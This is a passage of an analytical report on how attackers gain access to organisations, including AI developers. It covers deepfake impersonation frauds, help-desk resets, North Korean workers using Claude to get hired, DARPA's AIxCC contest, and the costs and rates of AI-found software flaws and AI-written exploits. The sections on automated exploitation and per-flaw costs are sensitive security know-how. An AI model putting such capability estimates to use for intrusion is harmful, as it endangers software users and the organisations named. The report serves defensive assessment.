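A smaller fraud followed on 20 May 2024. An employee of a multinational trading company received a WhatsApp message from someone posing as the CFO of its British head office, and joined a video conference that lasted nearly 30 minutes. The employee then sent almost HK$4 million to a local account. According to the Hong Kong Government, the police again believed that the fraudster had altered public videos and played them during the meeting. The case suggests that a prepared recording can deceive a victim for nearly half an hour if the victim expects to listen.

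Both investigations were still open in June 2024. That December, the Hong Kong Government's *LCQ21* counted three deepfake frauds from January to November. It described only the latest as solved, a dating and cryptocurrency scam in which the police arrested 27 people. Saunders, writing almost two years after the Arup fraud, knew of no arrests in that case. No court has therefore tested the police account of the Arup fraud, which investigators had to reconstruct without the fraudsters.

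### Money without a foothold

Arup said the fraudsters had compromised none of its internal systems. Its chief information officer, Rob Greig, said in the World Economic Forum's *This happens more frequently than people realize* (2025) that the fraud had not affected any data either, and called it "technology-enhanced social engineering". The employee already had the authority to make payments, so the fraudsters did not need an account of their own. They could use the employee's access for a week, until the employee stopped cooperating.

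The Arup case shows that a prepared video can overcome an employee's suspicion, but not that the attackers could have used the same meeting to get into an account. An employee who makes 15 large payments for a false CFO might also reveal a password or install a program. But a finance worker makes payments every day, while a CFO's request for a password would be unusual, and the company may also use phishing-resistant login.

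Fraud victims also have a chance of getting their money back, because banks can freeze an account that has received stolen money, whereas nobody can freeze a copied file. In March 2025, police in Singapore and Hong Kong recovered more than 670,000 Singapore dollars from a scam involving digital impersonation (Singapore Police Force, *Singapore And Hong Kong Police Force Recover Over $670,000 In A Scam*, 2025).

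In at least one case, a cloned voice reportedly helped an attacker get into a company's systems. Retool, an American company whose software other firms use to build internal tools, published an account of a break-in in August 2023. An employee had entered login details on a fake page after receiving a text message. Someone then phoned the employee, posing as a member of the IT team and, according to Retool, using a deepfake of that colleague's voice. The employee grew suspicious during the call but still gave the caller a login code. The attacker then took over the accounts of 27 Retool customers, all in the cryptocurrency business.

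The caller also knew the office's floor plan, colleagues' names and the company's internal processes. This knowledge may have mattered as much as the voice, and Retool's account gives no way to separate their effects. But the account does describe the full path from deceiving a person to using a system, which the Arup case lacks.

### Help desks that reset the wrong person's account

Large companies have a help desk that restores access for employees who have lost a password or a phone. An impostor who convinces the help desk can get into an account without deceiving its owner. In April 2025 criminals used impersonation to break into two British retailers, Marks & Spencer (M&S) and the Co-op, and executives of both described the attacks to Parliament.

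At the Co-op, the attackers impersonated an employee, answered several security questions correctly and got the employee's account reset. Rob Elsey, the company's chief digital information officer, says in the Business and Trade Sub-Committee's *Oral evidence* (2025) that they began to misuse the account about an hour later. The company's defences detected the misuse within minutes and restricted the account, and staff spent the next 12 to 24 hours locking the attackers out of other accounts. The attackers still copied members' names, contact details and dates of birth.

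On Thursday, six days after the break-in, the Co-op found software inside its network trying to contact a website that the attackers controlled. The company blocked the traffic before any ransomware arrived. By then the intrusion had spread to what Elsey called "main controllers", probably the machines that manage accounts across a network, and the company had to rebuild about 40 key systems. The attackers had come close to controlling that part of the network by using a false identity in a single reset request. They didn't get further partly because the Co-op had separated its payment systems and online shops from the rest of the network.

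M&S detected its break-in later and suffered more damage. The attackers got in on 17 April through what M&S's chairman, Archie Norman, called "sophisticated impersonation", and the company found them on the 19th. Norman told the Business and Trade Sub-Committee that they had posed as a particular person, with that person's details, rather than simply asking for a new password. The entry also involved a third party. About 50,000 people, including contractors, work on M&S's systems, and Norman said an attacker might need to succeed with only one of them. M&S expected to lose £300 million of profit before insurance and other recoveries.

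Neither company's account of how the attackers got in involves AI, and the attackers had little need for it. Jamie MacColl, a researcher at the British defence think tank RUSI, told the same Business and Trade Sub-Committee that Scattered Spider, the group widely blamed for the attacks, consists mostly of young English-speaking criminals in Western countries. MacColl estimated that a few individuals gained the first access and said they used ready-made services from Russian criminals for the ransomware. MacColl added that the tactics had not changed in four to five years because they still paid well. Two days after the hearing, Britain's National Crime Agency arrested four people aged 17 to 20 on suspicion of involvement.

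These callers spoke fluent English, sounded like plausible colleagues and knew what a help desk would ask. Not all criminals have these skills. Ciaran Martin, a former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), told the committee that about three quarters of known ransomware comes from Russia or nearby, and that English-speaking attackers are still a minority. AI that can hold a telephone conversation in natural English could let many more groups try the same trick.

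After the attacks, Ellison and Whitehouse, in the NCSC's *Incidents impacting retailers*, urged companies to review how their help desks confirm a caller's identity before resetting a password, especially for accounts with extensive permissions. This advice does not depend on staff recognising a false voice. The same applies to registering the physical keys and devices used for phishing-resistant login, because if a telephone call is enough to register a new key, an impostor can do so without stealing the old one.

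### Workers hired under false identities

A new remote employee receives a laptop, an account and some permissions, which give an impostor a foothold in the company's systems. For years, North Korea has placed IT workers in remote jobs under false identities, mainly to earn salaries for its government, which is under heavy international sanctions.

Anthropic's threat report of August 2025 described how North Korean operators had used its Claude models to get and keep jobs at large American technology companies. Claude helped them invent professional backgrounds, pass coding tests and do the daily work once hired. Some apparently could not write basic code or communicate professionally in English without it. Such workers used to need years of training, and Anthropic concluded that AI had removed this bottleneck.

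This is some of the most direct evidence that AI can help people gain access they lack the skills to get themselves. But the scheme began before language models were available, and Anthropic saw only what the operators asked its model. The number of workers who would have failed the interview without AI is unknown.

The scheme in American court cases also relies on people in the United States, whose role AI can't replace. Employers send laptops to an American address, where someone has to receive them, keep them running and let the worker connect from abroad. In June 2025 the US Justice Department announced searches of 29 known or suspected "laptop farms" in 16 states. According to one of the indictments, a group used the identities of more than 80 Americans to get jobs at more than 100 companies. The following month a federal court sentenced Christina Chapman, who ran a laptop farm at home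 in Arizona, to 102 months in prison. She had helped workers get jobs at 309 American companies in a scheme that brought in more than $17 million.

These numbers are surprising next to RAND's scores, which give even a criminal syndicate at most a 20 percent chance of getting a candidate hired. They aren't directly comparable, because RAND counted only progress towards the weights, while a worker who wants a salary can apply to hundreds of employers and take any job offered. North Korea is also a state, not a syndicate. But RAND's experts scored this route in 2024, and AI has since become much better at the false documents, interviews and coding tests it requires.

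The FBI warned in January 2025 that North Korean workers had copied employers' code to personal accounts, and had used AI and face-swapping software in video interviews to hide who they were. KnowBe4, an American security training company, hired a North Korean worker as a software engineer in 2024 after four video interviews and a background check. The applicant had submitted a stock photo altered with AI. The new employee's laptop began loading malware soon after it arrived, and the company's security team isolated it about 25 minutes after the first alert. KnowBe4 said it had lost no data, partly because it gave new employees very limited access.

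AI companies are among the targets. The Justice Department announced in June 2025 that someone overseas had used a supposed employee's laptop to reach technical data, including files under American export controls, at a California defence contractor that develops AI-powered equipment. Okta, which sells login software, reported in 2025 that North Korean applicants had also sought interviews at AI companies. Neither Anthropic nor the prosecutors named a leading AI developer among the employers, although employees of such developers have received phishing emails. The contractor's case shows that a false employee can reach valuable files at a company working on AI, but it is little evidence that one could reach model weights, which a developer can keep from most of its real employees too.

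### Attempts that an employee stopped

In July 2024 an executive at Ferrari received messages and then a call from someone who sounded like the chief executive, Benedetto Vigna, including his southern Italian accent. The executive asked for the title of a book that Vigna had recommended a few days earlier, and the caller hung up, Bloomberg reported.

In April 2024 an employee of the password-manager company LastPass received WhatsApp calls, texts and a voicemail that imitated the chief executive. The employee was suspicious because the company did not normally do business on WhatsApp and the messages were oddly urgent. The employee ignored them and told the security team.

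Later that year, attackers tried to obtain login details from dozens of employees at the cloud security company Wiz by sending them a voice message that imitated their chief executive, Assaf Rappaport. They had cloned his voice from a conference talk. Rappaport told a technology conference that employees noticed because he gets nervous when speaking in public and sounds different in everyday conversation. The attempt is especially relevant to AI developers because the attackers wanted access rather than a payment.

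An attempted fraud against the advertising company WPP also failed. According to the *Guardian*, fraudsters set up a video meeting in 2024 using a cloned voice and footage of its chief executive, Mark Read. WPP credited its staff's vigilance but did not describe a particular check.

In early 2025 a founder of Vidoc Security Lab, a start-up that finds security flaws in software, suspected that a job applicant was using a face swap during an interview and asked the applicant to put a hand in front of their face. The applicant refused, and the founder ended the interview. The Hong Kong Government recommends a similar test, asking callers to turn their head. *Not All Challenges Are Equal* found that such requests did not reliably expose face swaps in its live sessions.

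The Ferrari executive's question would still work against a perfect imitation. The Co-op's help desk also tested the caller's knowledge, and the attackers passed. The difference may be that a help desk asks set questions, whose answers an attacker can collect beforehand, while the executive made one up from a recent private conversation. A help desk can't ask such questions of thousands of employees it has never met, but it can call the employee back on a number already on file or ask their manager to confirm the request. Arup's employee uncovered the fraud with a similar check, by contacting head office, but only after the transfers.

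### Missing failures and doubtful AI

Case reports can't show how often such attempts fail. A company that loses HK$200 million has to tell its bank, its insurers and the police, but one whose employee hangs up doesn't need to tell anyone. Greig said that Arup faced attacks every week. The published cases don't show whether fraudsters had tried the video-meeting trick on ten companies before Arup, which would make it an alarming method, or on ten thousand, which would make it a poor one.

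Official counts are of limited use. The Hong Kong police began keeping separate figures for deepfake fraud in 2023 and had recorded three cases by the end of May 2024. One involved a gang that had used face-swapping software to apply for online loans worth HK$200,000. Chen and Hu note that the identity-verification company Sumsub reported a tenfold rise in deepfake cases in Hong Kong over roughly the same period. Sumsub sells protection against deepfakes and sees attempts to pass identity checks, which may never become police cases, so the two sources probably count different things.

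The few cases that reach the police can involve very large losses. *Hong Kong police reveal small rise in number of online scams* (Lo, 2024) reports 13,097 online frauds and HK$2.2 billion in losses in the first five months of 2024. The Arup fraud and the smaller one in May made up about 9 percent of those losses. *HK police upgrade Scameter app with AI engine scam rankings* (The Standard) reports that the city's largest single fraud in the first nine months of 2025, at HK$145 million, also involved a deepfake, this time of the victim's acquaintance. Investigators are more likely to find out how a fraud worked when the loss is large, so small deepfake frauds may be missing from the count.

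For many other crimes, nobody records whether the criminals used AI. The Hong Kong Government said in 2026 that the police do not break down blackmail cases by whether AI was used, because AI is a tool and not a category of crime.

Even the victim may not know whether a voice was faked with AI. In July 2026 the Hong Kong police described a person who had lost more than HK$10 million after receiving voice messages that sounded just like their father, according to the Hong Kong China News Agency's *香港有騙徒偽裝受害者父親發訊息詐騙千萬港元* (2026). The fraudsters had stolen the father's WhatsApp account and sent the messages from it, which would make them persuasive even without a perfect voice. The police warned that criminals may use AI to imitate voices but did not say that these criminals had.

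Where the criminals did use AI, they might have succeeded without it. In 2015 and 2016 a gang impersonated the French defence minister, Jean-Yves Le Drian, in telephone and video calls to wealthy people and asked them for money to free hostages. For the video calls, one member wore a silicone mask and sat in a dimly lit copy of a ministerial office. The gang took about €55 million, more than twice what Arup lost. AI has made this kind of disguise much cheaper. Greig needed about 45 minutes and free software to make a live deepfake of himself, though he did not find it very convincing.

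## DARPA's competition in automated bug finding

An attacker who cannot deceive an employee may still get in through a flaw in the organisation's software. Finding new flaws has traditionally taken skilled people a lot of time, and RAND's experts thought amateurs were unlikely to manage it. The AI Cyber Challenge (AIxCC) tested whether software could find flaws by itself. The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds research for the US military, ran the contest from 2023 to 2025 with a health research agency, ARPA-H. DARPA wanted to protect open-source software, whose code anyone can read and reuse, with systems that would find and repair its flaws. Banks, utilities and hospitals all depend on this software.

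### Planted flaws and no human help

Forty-two teams entered and seven reached the final in August 2025. Trail of Bits (2025), the American security company that came second, reports that each finalist received $2 million to improve its system in the year before the final. The most detailed account of the final is *SoK: DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge* (Cen Zhang, Park and colleagues, 2026), which draws on the organisers' data and the code of all seven systems. Several of the researchers who wrote it were on the winning team, Team Atlanta, and others were on two other finalist teams.

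The organisers copied 24 real open-source projects, including the data-transfer program curl and the network analyser Wireshark, and planted flaws in most of them. The projects ranged from 16,000 to 4.9 million lines of code. Experts wrote most of the 63 flaws by hand so that language models could not recall them from training data. About half could be anywhere in a project. The rest were in a recent change to the code, and the organisers showed the competing systems which lines had changed. Not all the flaws were subtle. In *AIxCC curl details* (2025), curl's maintainer calls one of them "rather crude" and another almost a duplicate of it.

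The final lasted about 143 hours. Each team could spend up to $85,000 on cloud computing and $50,000 on language models. According to *PatchIsland* (2026), the teams could not interact with their systems after deploying them. *ATLANTIS* (2025) adds that the systems had no internet access except to approved language models and the resources needed to build the systems.

A system earned up to two points for proving a flaw by producing an input that made the program misbehave, usually by crashing. A working patch earned up to six. Judging whether another tool's bug report was correct earned a smaller reward. Matching a flaw's proof, patch and report earned up to seven points, with an equal penalty for a wrong match. Slow answers earned less, and teams that submitted many wrong ones lost part of their score.

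An attacker needs the proof of a flaw but not the patch, so the final ranking is a poor guide to which system would be most useful for breaking in. The team 42-b3yond-6ug proved 41 flaws, more than any team except the winner, but came sixth, mostly because a bug in its own software lost it most of its points for patches.

### Language models and fuzzing

All seven systems relied on fuzzing, a technique that long predates language models. A fuzzer runs a program repeatedly with slightly altered inputs and checks for crashes. When an altered input reaches a part of the code that earlier ones did not, the fuzzer keeps it and alters it further. A fuzzer also needs a harness, a small piece of code that feeds the inputs to one part of the program. The organisers supplied the harnesses.

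Fuzzing works poorly when a program accepts only inputs in a strict format, because random changes usually break the format and the program rejects the input before reaching the flaw. Six teams therefore had language models read the code and write small scripts that produced valid starting inputs for the fuzzer. Some also used the models when the fuzzer got stuck.

Five teams also gave the models a more independent role. The models looked for suspicious code and tried to write an input that would trigger the flaw, often with the debugging tools a human would use. If an attempt failed, the system passed the input to the fuzzer, which might alter it enough to cause a crash. Theori, which came third, let its models direct most of the work. Trail of Bits used models only where older tools fell short, and avoided the most expensive models.

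To patch a bug, a model proposed a change to the code. The system then checked whether the program still built, still passed its usual tests and no longer crashed on the input that had triggered the bug. If any check failed, the model tried again.

To measure what the language models added, Cen Zhang and colleagues ran ordinary fuzzing, without AI, on the same 63 flaws. It found 34 of them. It found 30 of the 40 in C projects but only 4 of the 23 in Java projects, partly because the Java projects' inputs had to follow more complicated rules. The competing systems found 22 flaws that fuzzing missed, so AI probably made the difference for about two fifths of the 54 planted flaws the teams found together.

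That share is approximate. The fuzzer had up to six hours per harness in each of three runs, and a longer search or another fuzzer might have found more. It also ran in a laboratory, without the practical problems that the teams' systems had during the contest.

Fifteen of the 22 flaws were in recent changes to the code, which narrowed the models' search. Others required an input in a complicated format or one that met a particular condition, which a model could work out from the code. The models did worse when an input had to pass through several steps of encryption, because their errors accumulated.

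### Results of the semifinal and final

DARPA (2024) reported the semifinal results, and its *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025) gives those of the final. The average times and the number of flaws planted in the semifinal come from *Announcing the Winners of DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge*, the slides that Carney, the programme manager, showed at the prize-giving.

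| | Semifinal, 2024 | Final, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Systems | Nearly 40 | 7 |
| Planted flaws | 59 | 63 |
| Planted flaws found | 22 (37%) | 54 (86%) |
| Planted flaws patched | 15 (25%) | 43 (68%) |
| Real flaws found | 1 | 18 |
| Patches for real flaws | None reported | 11 |
| Average time to patch | 2 hours | 45 minutes |

The systems in the final analysed about 54 million lines of code. The real flaws were already in the projects that the organisers copied, rather than planted for the competition.

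Many reports give lower percentages for the final. Carney's slides list 70 planted flaws, which makes the shares 77 percent found and 61 percent patched. The organisers later recounted 63 planted flaws, with no change to the numbers found and patched, and DARPA corrected its announcement. Cen Zhang and colleagues also count 63 in the competition's database, so the correct figures are 86 percent found and 68 percent patched. The old total still appears in DARPA's podcast episode *AIxCC* (2025), and The Record's *AI Cyber Challenge winners at DEF CON 2025* (2025) still gives 77 percent. DARPA's corrected announcement wrongly describes 68 percent as the share of identified flaws that the teams patched. The 43 patches cover 68 percent of the planted flaws and 80 percent of the identified ones.

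The improvement since the semifinal is large, but better AI explains only part of it. The teams had spent a year and $2 million each on their systems. The projects, flaws and rules were also different. In the semifinal, a system could earn points for a patch only if it had also proved that the flaw existed, which held back systems that were better at fixing flaws than finding them. The organisers dropped this requirement for the final. They also used the standard format of OSS-Fuzz, Google's fuzzing service for open-source projects, which spared the teams much of the work of adapting their systems to each project.

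The totals also combine all the teams' results, and no single system found 54 planted flaws. Team Atlanta submitted 43 distinct valid proofs and Trail of Bits submitted 28, though both counts may include some proofs of real flaws.

But the ban on human help made the systems look weaker than they were, because a criminal using one could restart it when it failed. Trail of Bits's and Theori's systems did well at first and then almost stopped scoring, probably because Wireshark filled their disks. Another team's system, Lacrosse, ran out of memory early on and never recovered. Cen Zhang and colleagues estimate that a system using only basic techniques would have finished in the top three if it had run reliably.

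### What $152 paid for

DARPA said the average cost per competition task was about $152 and compared this with bug bounties, the rewards companies pay people who report flaws, which range from hundreds to hundreds of thousands of dollars. Carney's slides define the $152 as the cost per successful proof, patch, report assessment or bundle (a set of matched submissions about one flaw). Companies normally pay bounties for real flaws they did not know about, but a success in the contest could be a correct verdict on somebody else's bug report, so $152 is not the cost of finding a new flaw with AI.

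A success could also be a duplicate. The teams spent about $359,000, which at $152 per success comes to about 2,360 successes. Cen Zhang and colleagues count only 590 distinct submissions, including wrong ones, so most of the successes must have been repeats. Lacrosse's broken system alone submitted more than 1,200 proofs of a single flaw, which could account for half of the total.

Together, the teams found 72 different flaws, 54 planted and 18 real. Dividing the $359,000 by 72 gives about $5,000 per flaw. This better measures what the whole contest cost per discovery, although the money also paid for the patches. It is too high an estimate for one attacker running one system, because several teams often paid to find the same flaw. The table below uses the spending and accuracy figures from Cen Zhang and colleagues to work out the cost for each team.

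| Team, in final order | Flaws validly proved | Valid patches | Total spending | Spending per proved flaw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Team Atlanta | 43 | 31 | $103,300 | $2,400 |
| Trail of Bits | 28 | 19 | $39,600 | $1,410 |
| Theori | 34 | 20 | $31,800 | $940 |
| All You Need IS A Fuzzing Brain | 28 | 14 | $75,400 | $2,690 |
| Shellphish | 28 | 11 | $57,800 | $2,060 |
| 42-b3yond-6ug | 41 | 3 | $39,800 | $970 |
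| Lacrosse | 1 | 1 | $7,800 | $7,800 |

RAND's amateur, with $1,000, could afford about one flaw at the lowest of these prices. But most of the flaws were planted, and an attacker can use only real ones. Dividing the whole cost of the contest by the 18 real flaws gives about $20,000 each, which is twice the budget of RAND's lone professional and a small fraction of the criminal syndicate's $1 million. This figure probably overstates the cost of looking for real flaws alone, since the systems spent much of their effort on planted ones and on patches.

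None of these figures includes the cost of building the systems. Trail of Bits estimates that the seven teams together put in thousands of hours of research and engineering. An attacker may not have to repeat that work, because DARPA required the finalists to publish their code.

Language models accounted for about $82,000 of the spending. The rest went to computing, much of it for fuzzing, so cheaper models alone would not have made the contest much cheaper.

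### From a crash to a way in

The contest measured the first part of an attacker's work. A proof showed that an input could make a test copy of the program misbehave, which is short of a working exploit, and some crashes never lead to one. AIxCC used real software but did not have machines exploit the flaws they found. DARPA's earlier Cyber Grand Challenge, which ended in 2016, did include exploitation, but in simplified software made for the purpose.

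The competition also had no security team watching for strange traffic, and the systems had no accounts to take over or network to cross. The results are therefore relevant to only part of RAND's score for finding and exploiting zero-days, and they don't measure what happens after an attacker gets in.

The systems had the source code and, in the scored tasks, ready-made harnesses. The organisers did not score five further tasks that had no harness. Attackers also have the code for open-source software, and often the harnesses, because OSS-Fuzz publishes them. AI developers use a good deal of open-source software, so attackers targeting them could have the same advantage. They would not have it against commercial products whose makers keep the code secret, including many of the edge devices that outsiders reach first. Cybersecurity Dive reports that Trail of Bits had to build an entirely new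 system when it later turned to medical devices, for which it had only the compiled software.

### Real flaws and released tools

In August 2025, DARPA announced 18 real flaws, six in C projects and 12 in Java projects, and 11 patches, all for the Java flaws. Cen Zhang and colleagues, working later from the full records, count 25 real flaws in ten projects, and 12 patches. The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry body, arranged for independent engineers to check the finds before anyone reported them to the projects' volunteers. The engineers reproduced 27 issues, according to Woeste's *Hack to the Future*.

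An issue that engineers can reproduce may still be useless to an attacker. Woeste explains that the projects do not regard some of the 27 as security problems. The maintainers of Apache POI, a library for reading office documents, warn users to expect errors when it processes a document, so an input that only causes an error is not a security flaw. Some projects had fixed their flaws before the engineers got to them, and OSS-Fuzz had already found another flaw. Woeste does not say how many remained, so 18 may be too high a count of real security flaws, even though the later tallies are larger.

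All seven teams published their systems, as the rules required, but this was of limited use to most people, including criminals. Chin, Kim and colleagues (2026) found in *OSS-CRS* that the systems were largely unusable outside their original teams, because each depended on the contest's cloud set-up, which no longer exists. They built a common platform that runs the systems without that set-up. *OSS-CRS* reports that Team Atlanta's system, once moved to this platform, found ten previously unknown bugs in eight projects, three of them of high severity. OpenSSF took over the platform in April 2026, as Diecks (2026) announced in *From AIxCC to OpenSSF*. Trail of Bits had already released a version of its own system that runs on a laptop.

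With their developers' help, the systems have since found many more real flaws than they did in the final. DARPA offered another $1.4 million to finalists who used their systems on important software. By March 2026 the teams had found 83 flaws in more than 30 projects, including Android, Linux and the database SQLite, and had earned $830,000, Cybersecurity Dive reports. Woeste lists flaws found by individual teams, and some of these flaws may be among the 83. FuzzingBrain, which came fourth, had found 62 flaws in 26 projects. Maintainers had confirmed 43 of them and fixed 36. Team Atlanta had found 25 flaws in 16 projects.

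These later results give better evidence than the contest did that such systems work on software people use, because nobody planted the flaws. They give weaker evidence about automation, because people chose the targets and the teams had to adapt their systems to look for real flaws and to write reports humans could read.

Defenders have been slower to use the tools than DARPA hoped. Tyler Nighswander of Theori told Cybersecurity Dive that his company had signed agreements with fewer than five operators of critical infrastructure. Some operators thought their own security staff were enough, and others could not get permission. An attacker doesn't need permission, but someone who finds a flaw in a widely used open-source library can protect many of these operators by getting the library fixed.

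Defenders also have the problem that a patch can pass every automatic test and still be wrong. It may stop the crash but leave the underlying flaw, or it may change what the program does. In the final, 16 percent of the patches from one of the two leading teams were wrong, as were 21 percent of those from the other. Attackers have less of this problem because a failed attempt to crash a program is usually obvious.

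The models in the final, such as OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, are now more than a year old. Team Atlanta's *Patching Vulnerabilities with Coding Agents in 2026* (2026) tested newer general-purpose coding agents on the same 63 planted flaws, giving them an input that triggered each one. The best agents correctly repaired about 45, compared with 33 for an agent using a model from early 2025. About a fifth of the patches that passed the automatic tests were still wrong. The experiment did not test the ability to find flaws, which has advanced faster than repair. In November 2026, OpenAI's *A thousand fewer paths to root* reported a single run that validated 948 flaws in the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, and generated patches for them. The run cost $1.2 million, or about $1,270 per flaw. Each flaw let someone with limited access to a machine gain greater control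 of it.

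## AI bug finding in software that people use

Google was using AI to look for real flaws before DARPA's contest ended. Its agent, Big Sleep, is a joint project of Google DeepMind and Project Zero, a Google team that looks for zero-days. When Big Sleep found its first real flaw in 2024, people had to tell it where to look. By 2026, Google's agents were searching Chrome's code and drafting most of the fixes.

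### From SQLite to Chrome

The first flaw the agent found was in SQLite, a database engine built into many other programs. The team collected recent changes to SQLite's code, removed the trivial ones by hand and asked the agent to look for related problems that the developers might have missed. Google Project Zero explains that this suits language models better than an open-ended search because the agent has a definite starting point. SQLite's developers fixed the flaw on the day they heard about it, before it reached an official release. Fuzzing for 150 hours of processor time did not find the flaw, but the team thought a fuzzer built for a particular program would probably work at least as well as the agent.

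In July 2025 Google announced that Big Sleep had found another SQLite flaw, CVE-2025-6965, which only attackers had known about. Walker (2025), in *A summer of security*, wrote that Google believed this was the first time an AI agent had directly foiled an attempt to exploit a flaw. But according to The Record's *Google says ‘Big Sleep’ AI tool found bug hackers planned to use*, Google's threat intelligence staff had already noticed attackers preparing a zero-day, though they couldn't tell which flaw it was. They passed on the few clues they had, and colleagues used Big Sleep to find the flaw. Google would not say who the attackers were or what the clues were, so outsiders can't judge how far the clues had narrowed the search.

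The following month Google announced 20 more flaws in open-source software, including a multimedia framework and the Redis database. iTnews' *Google publishes 20 new vulnerabilities found by its Big Sleep AI* reports that Big Sleep found and reproduced them without human help. The flaws ranged from low to high impact, and the maintainers had not yet fixed them.

For Chrome, Google has also automated much of the work that follows the discovery of a flaw. Google's *Stronger with every update* (2026) describes an agent, built early in 2026, that searches the browser's code and found a flaw more than 13 years old. Other software filters incoming reports, tries to reproduce each flaw, rates its severity and sends it to the right developer. Other agents propose several repairs, criticise them and write tests. Chrome versions 149 and 150 fixed 1,072 security flaws, more than the previous 23 versions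 together. Google does not say how many of these flaws AI found, and reports from outside researchers had also risen sharply.

Developers can still overrule the severity rating, and they review each repair before it goes into the code. Google still pays outside researchers for finding the most difficult bugs, and it reports that fuzzing remains especially good at finding flaws that involve distant parts of the code.

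### Twelve flaws in OpenSSL

New bugs are hard to find in OpenSSL, a library that encrypts much of the world's internet traffic, because Google and others have fuzzed and audited it for two decades. On 27 January 2026 its maintainers released fixes for twelve zero-days, all of which the security company AISLE had found with its AI system. Three dated from 1998 to 2000, according to the company's account in Schneier on Security's *AI Found Twelve New Vulnerabilities in OpenSSL* (2026).

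OpenSSL rated one of the twelve flaws high severity, one moderate and ten low. Six of the low-severity flaws could only crash a program or exhaust its memory. The high-severity flaw might let an outsider run code on a machine, and exploits for it soon appeared online. It matters more than the other eleven combined in determining who can break into a company.

AISLE's researchers checked the findings before reporting them, and the maintainers checked them again and adopted the AI system's own fix in five cases. OpenSSL's *Vulnerabilities 3.6* also credits a finder from another company for the moderate flaw, so AISLE may not have been the only one to find it. AISLE sells its system, and its announcement doesn't give the cost of the search or the number of false alarms. The results do seem repeatable, since AISLE found five of the next seven OpenSSL flaws in April, according to Fort in *AISLE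 Discovers 20 OpenSSL Zero-Days in 6 Months*.

### Anthropic's and OpenAI's counts

The same month, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose model that it kept from the public because of its hacking ability. Selected companies and open-source developers could use it through Project Glasswing, a programme for defending important software. In *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) gave the model a program, its source code and a short request to find a flaw. The model made almost all its finds without further human help.

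A thousand runs on the operating system OpenBSD cost less than $20,000 and produced several dozen findings, or hundreds of dollars per finding. The most serious was a 27-year-old flaw that let an outsider crash a machine but not get into it. The run that found it cost under $50, but Carlini and colleagues note that nobody could have known beforehand which run would succeed. If one run in a thousand finds such a flaw, an amateur with RAND's $1,000, enough for about 50 runs, has a 5 percent chance of finding it, and a lone professional with $10,000 has about a 39 percent chance.

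Anthropic has also searched more than 1,000 open-source projects. Anthropic (2026) publishes running totals, which cover Mythos Preview and its other models.

| Stage, as of 2 November 2026 | Flaws |
|---|---|
| Candidates found by the models | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real | 6,009 (94.2% of those reviewed) |
| Reported to maintainers | 5,087 |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 3,635 |
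| Known to be patched | 629 |

The 94.2 percent figure covers only the candidates that people reviewed, and Anthropic sends the ones that look most serious for review first. A flaw counts as real even if somebody had already reported it or the maintainer does not intend to fix it. Of the 5,087 reported flaws, 3,225 went to maintainers without an outside check. More than 4,000 confirmed flaws had not yet gone to maintainers through the reviewed route, mostly because Anthropic and its partners lacked the capacity to report them.

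Severity is harder to agree on than whether a flaw exists. In April, Anthropic's contractors agreed exactly with the model's rating in 89 percent of 198 cases. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that by May, reviewers had checked 1,752 flaws that the model rated high or critical and confirmed that rating for 62.4 percent. In *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, Garrity (2026) compared the published ratings in September for flaws that both Claude and the maintainer had rated. Claude had rated 91.5 percent of them high or critical, while the maintainers had given those ratings to 51.3 percent. Maintainers are likely to know better how people use their software and whether an attacker could reach the faulty code.

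Garrity, who works for the security company VulnCheck, also found that Anthropic's public list contained more withdrawn findings (245) than fixed ones (202), and that its totals did not match one another. The security writer Bruce Schneier had already objected in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update* (Schneier on Security, 2026) that Anthropic released too few details for anyone to check its data. These objections apply more to the totals than to the model's ability to find bugs. Anthropic's partners reported similar results on their own code. For example, Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox while testing the model, and Cloudflare, whose network carries a large share of web traffic, found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them of high or critical severity.

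In one month of testing early in 2026, OpenAI's Codex Security tool scanned more than 1.2 million code changes and reported 792 critical and 10,561 high-severity findings, according to The Hacker News (2026). These are the tool's own findings, and although OpenAI reported that the rate of false alarms fell by more than half during testing, that doesn't show how many remained. OpenAI's November search of the Linux kernel provides firmer evidence on cost, at about $1,270 for each validated flaw.

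### From a flaw to a working exploit

A flaw usually gives an attacker one small ability that the program should have denied, such as reading or changing a piece of memory. An exploit has to turn that ability into something useful. Operating systems and browsers have several layers of protection, so an attacker often has to combine two to four flaws to get past them all. The exploit also has to be reliable, because an attacker may get only one attempt.

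Until 2026, AI was much worse at exploiting software flaws than at finding them. Carlini and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 flaws it had found in Firefox's JavaScript engine, the part of the browser that runs a web page's code. The model produced two working exploits in several hundred attempts. Mythos Preview, released only months later, produced 181 in a repeat of the experiment.

Two academic tests support this result, although Anthropic ran the Claude models in both. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues report in *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (2026) that Mythos Preview took full control of Chrome's JavaScript engine with 21 of 41 known flaws. Only one other model took full control, with two of the flaws and a special set-up. In the other test, models had two hours to exploit each of 898 known flaws in widely used software. With some of the software's usual protections switched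 off, Mythos Preview succeeded using the intended flaw in 157 cases and Opus 4.6 in 15.

Protections still made a large difference. Carlini and colleagues found many Linux flaws that an attacker could trigger from another machine, but after several thousand scans the model had not turned any of them into a working remote exploit. The model's only working Linux exploits required an existing account on the machine. In FreeBSD, a less protected operating system, the model found a 17-year-old flaw and wrote an exploit that gave an outsider full control of any machine running a certain file-sharing service. The security company Calif reports that Claude exploited Ladybird, a browser still in development, within hours, and estimates that exploiting a hardened browser would take a specialist team months.

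Mohan Pedhapati, technical chief of the security company Hacktron, asked Claude Opus to write an exploit for the browser engine inside the desktop version of Discord, a chat program. The engine was nine major versions out of date, and the exploit used a flaw that Google had already fixed. VPN Central's *Researcher says Claude Opus helped build a working Chrome exploit chain* reports that the exercise took about a week, 1,765 requests to the model and $2,283. It also took some 20 hours of Pedhapati's time, because the model kept getting stuck, losing track and guessing. The finished exploit opened the calculator program, the traditional harmless proof that an attacker's code can run.

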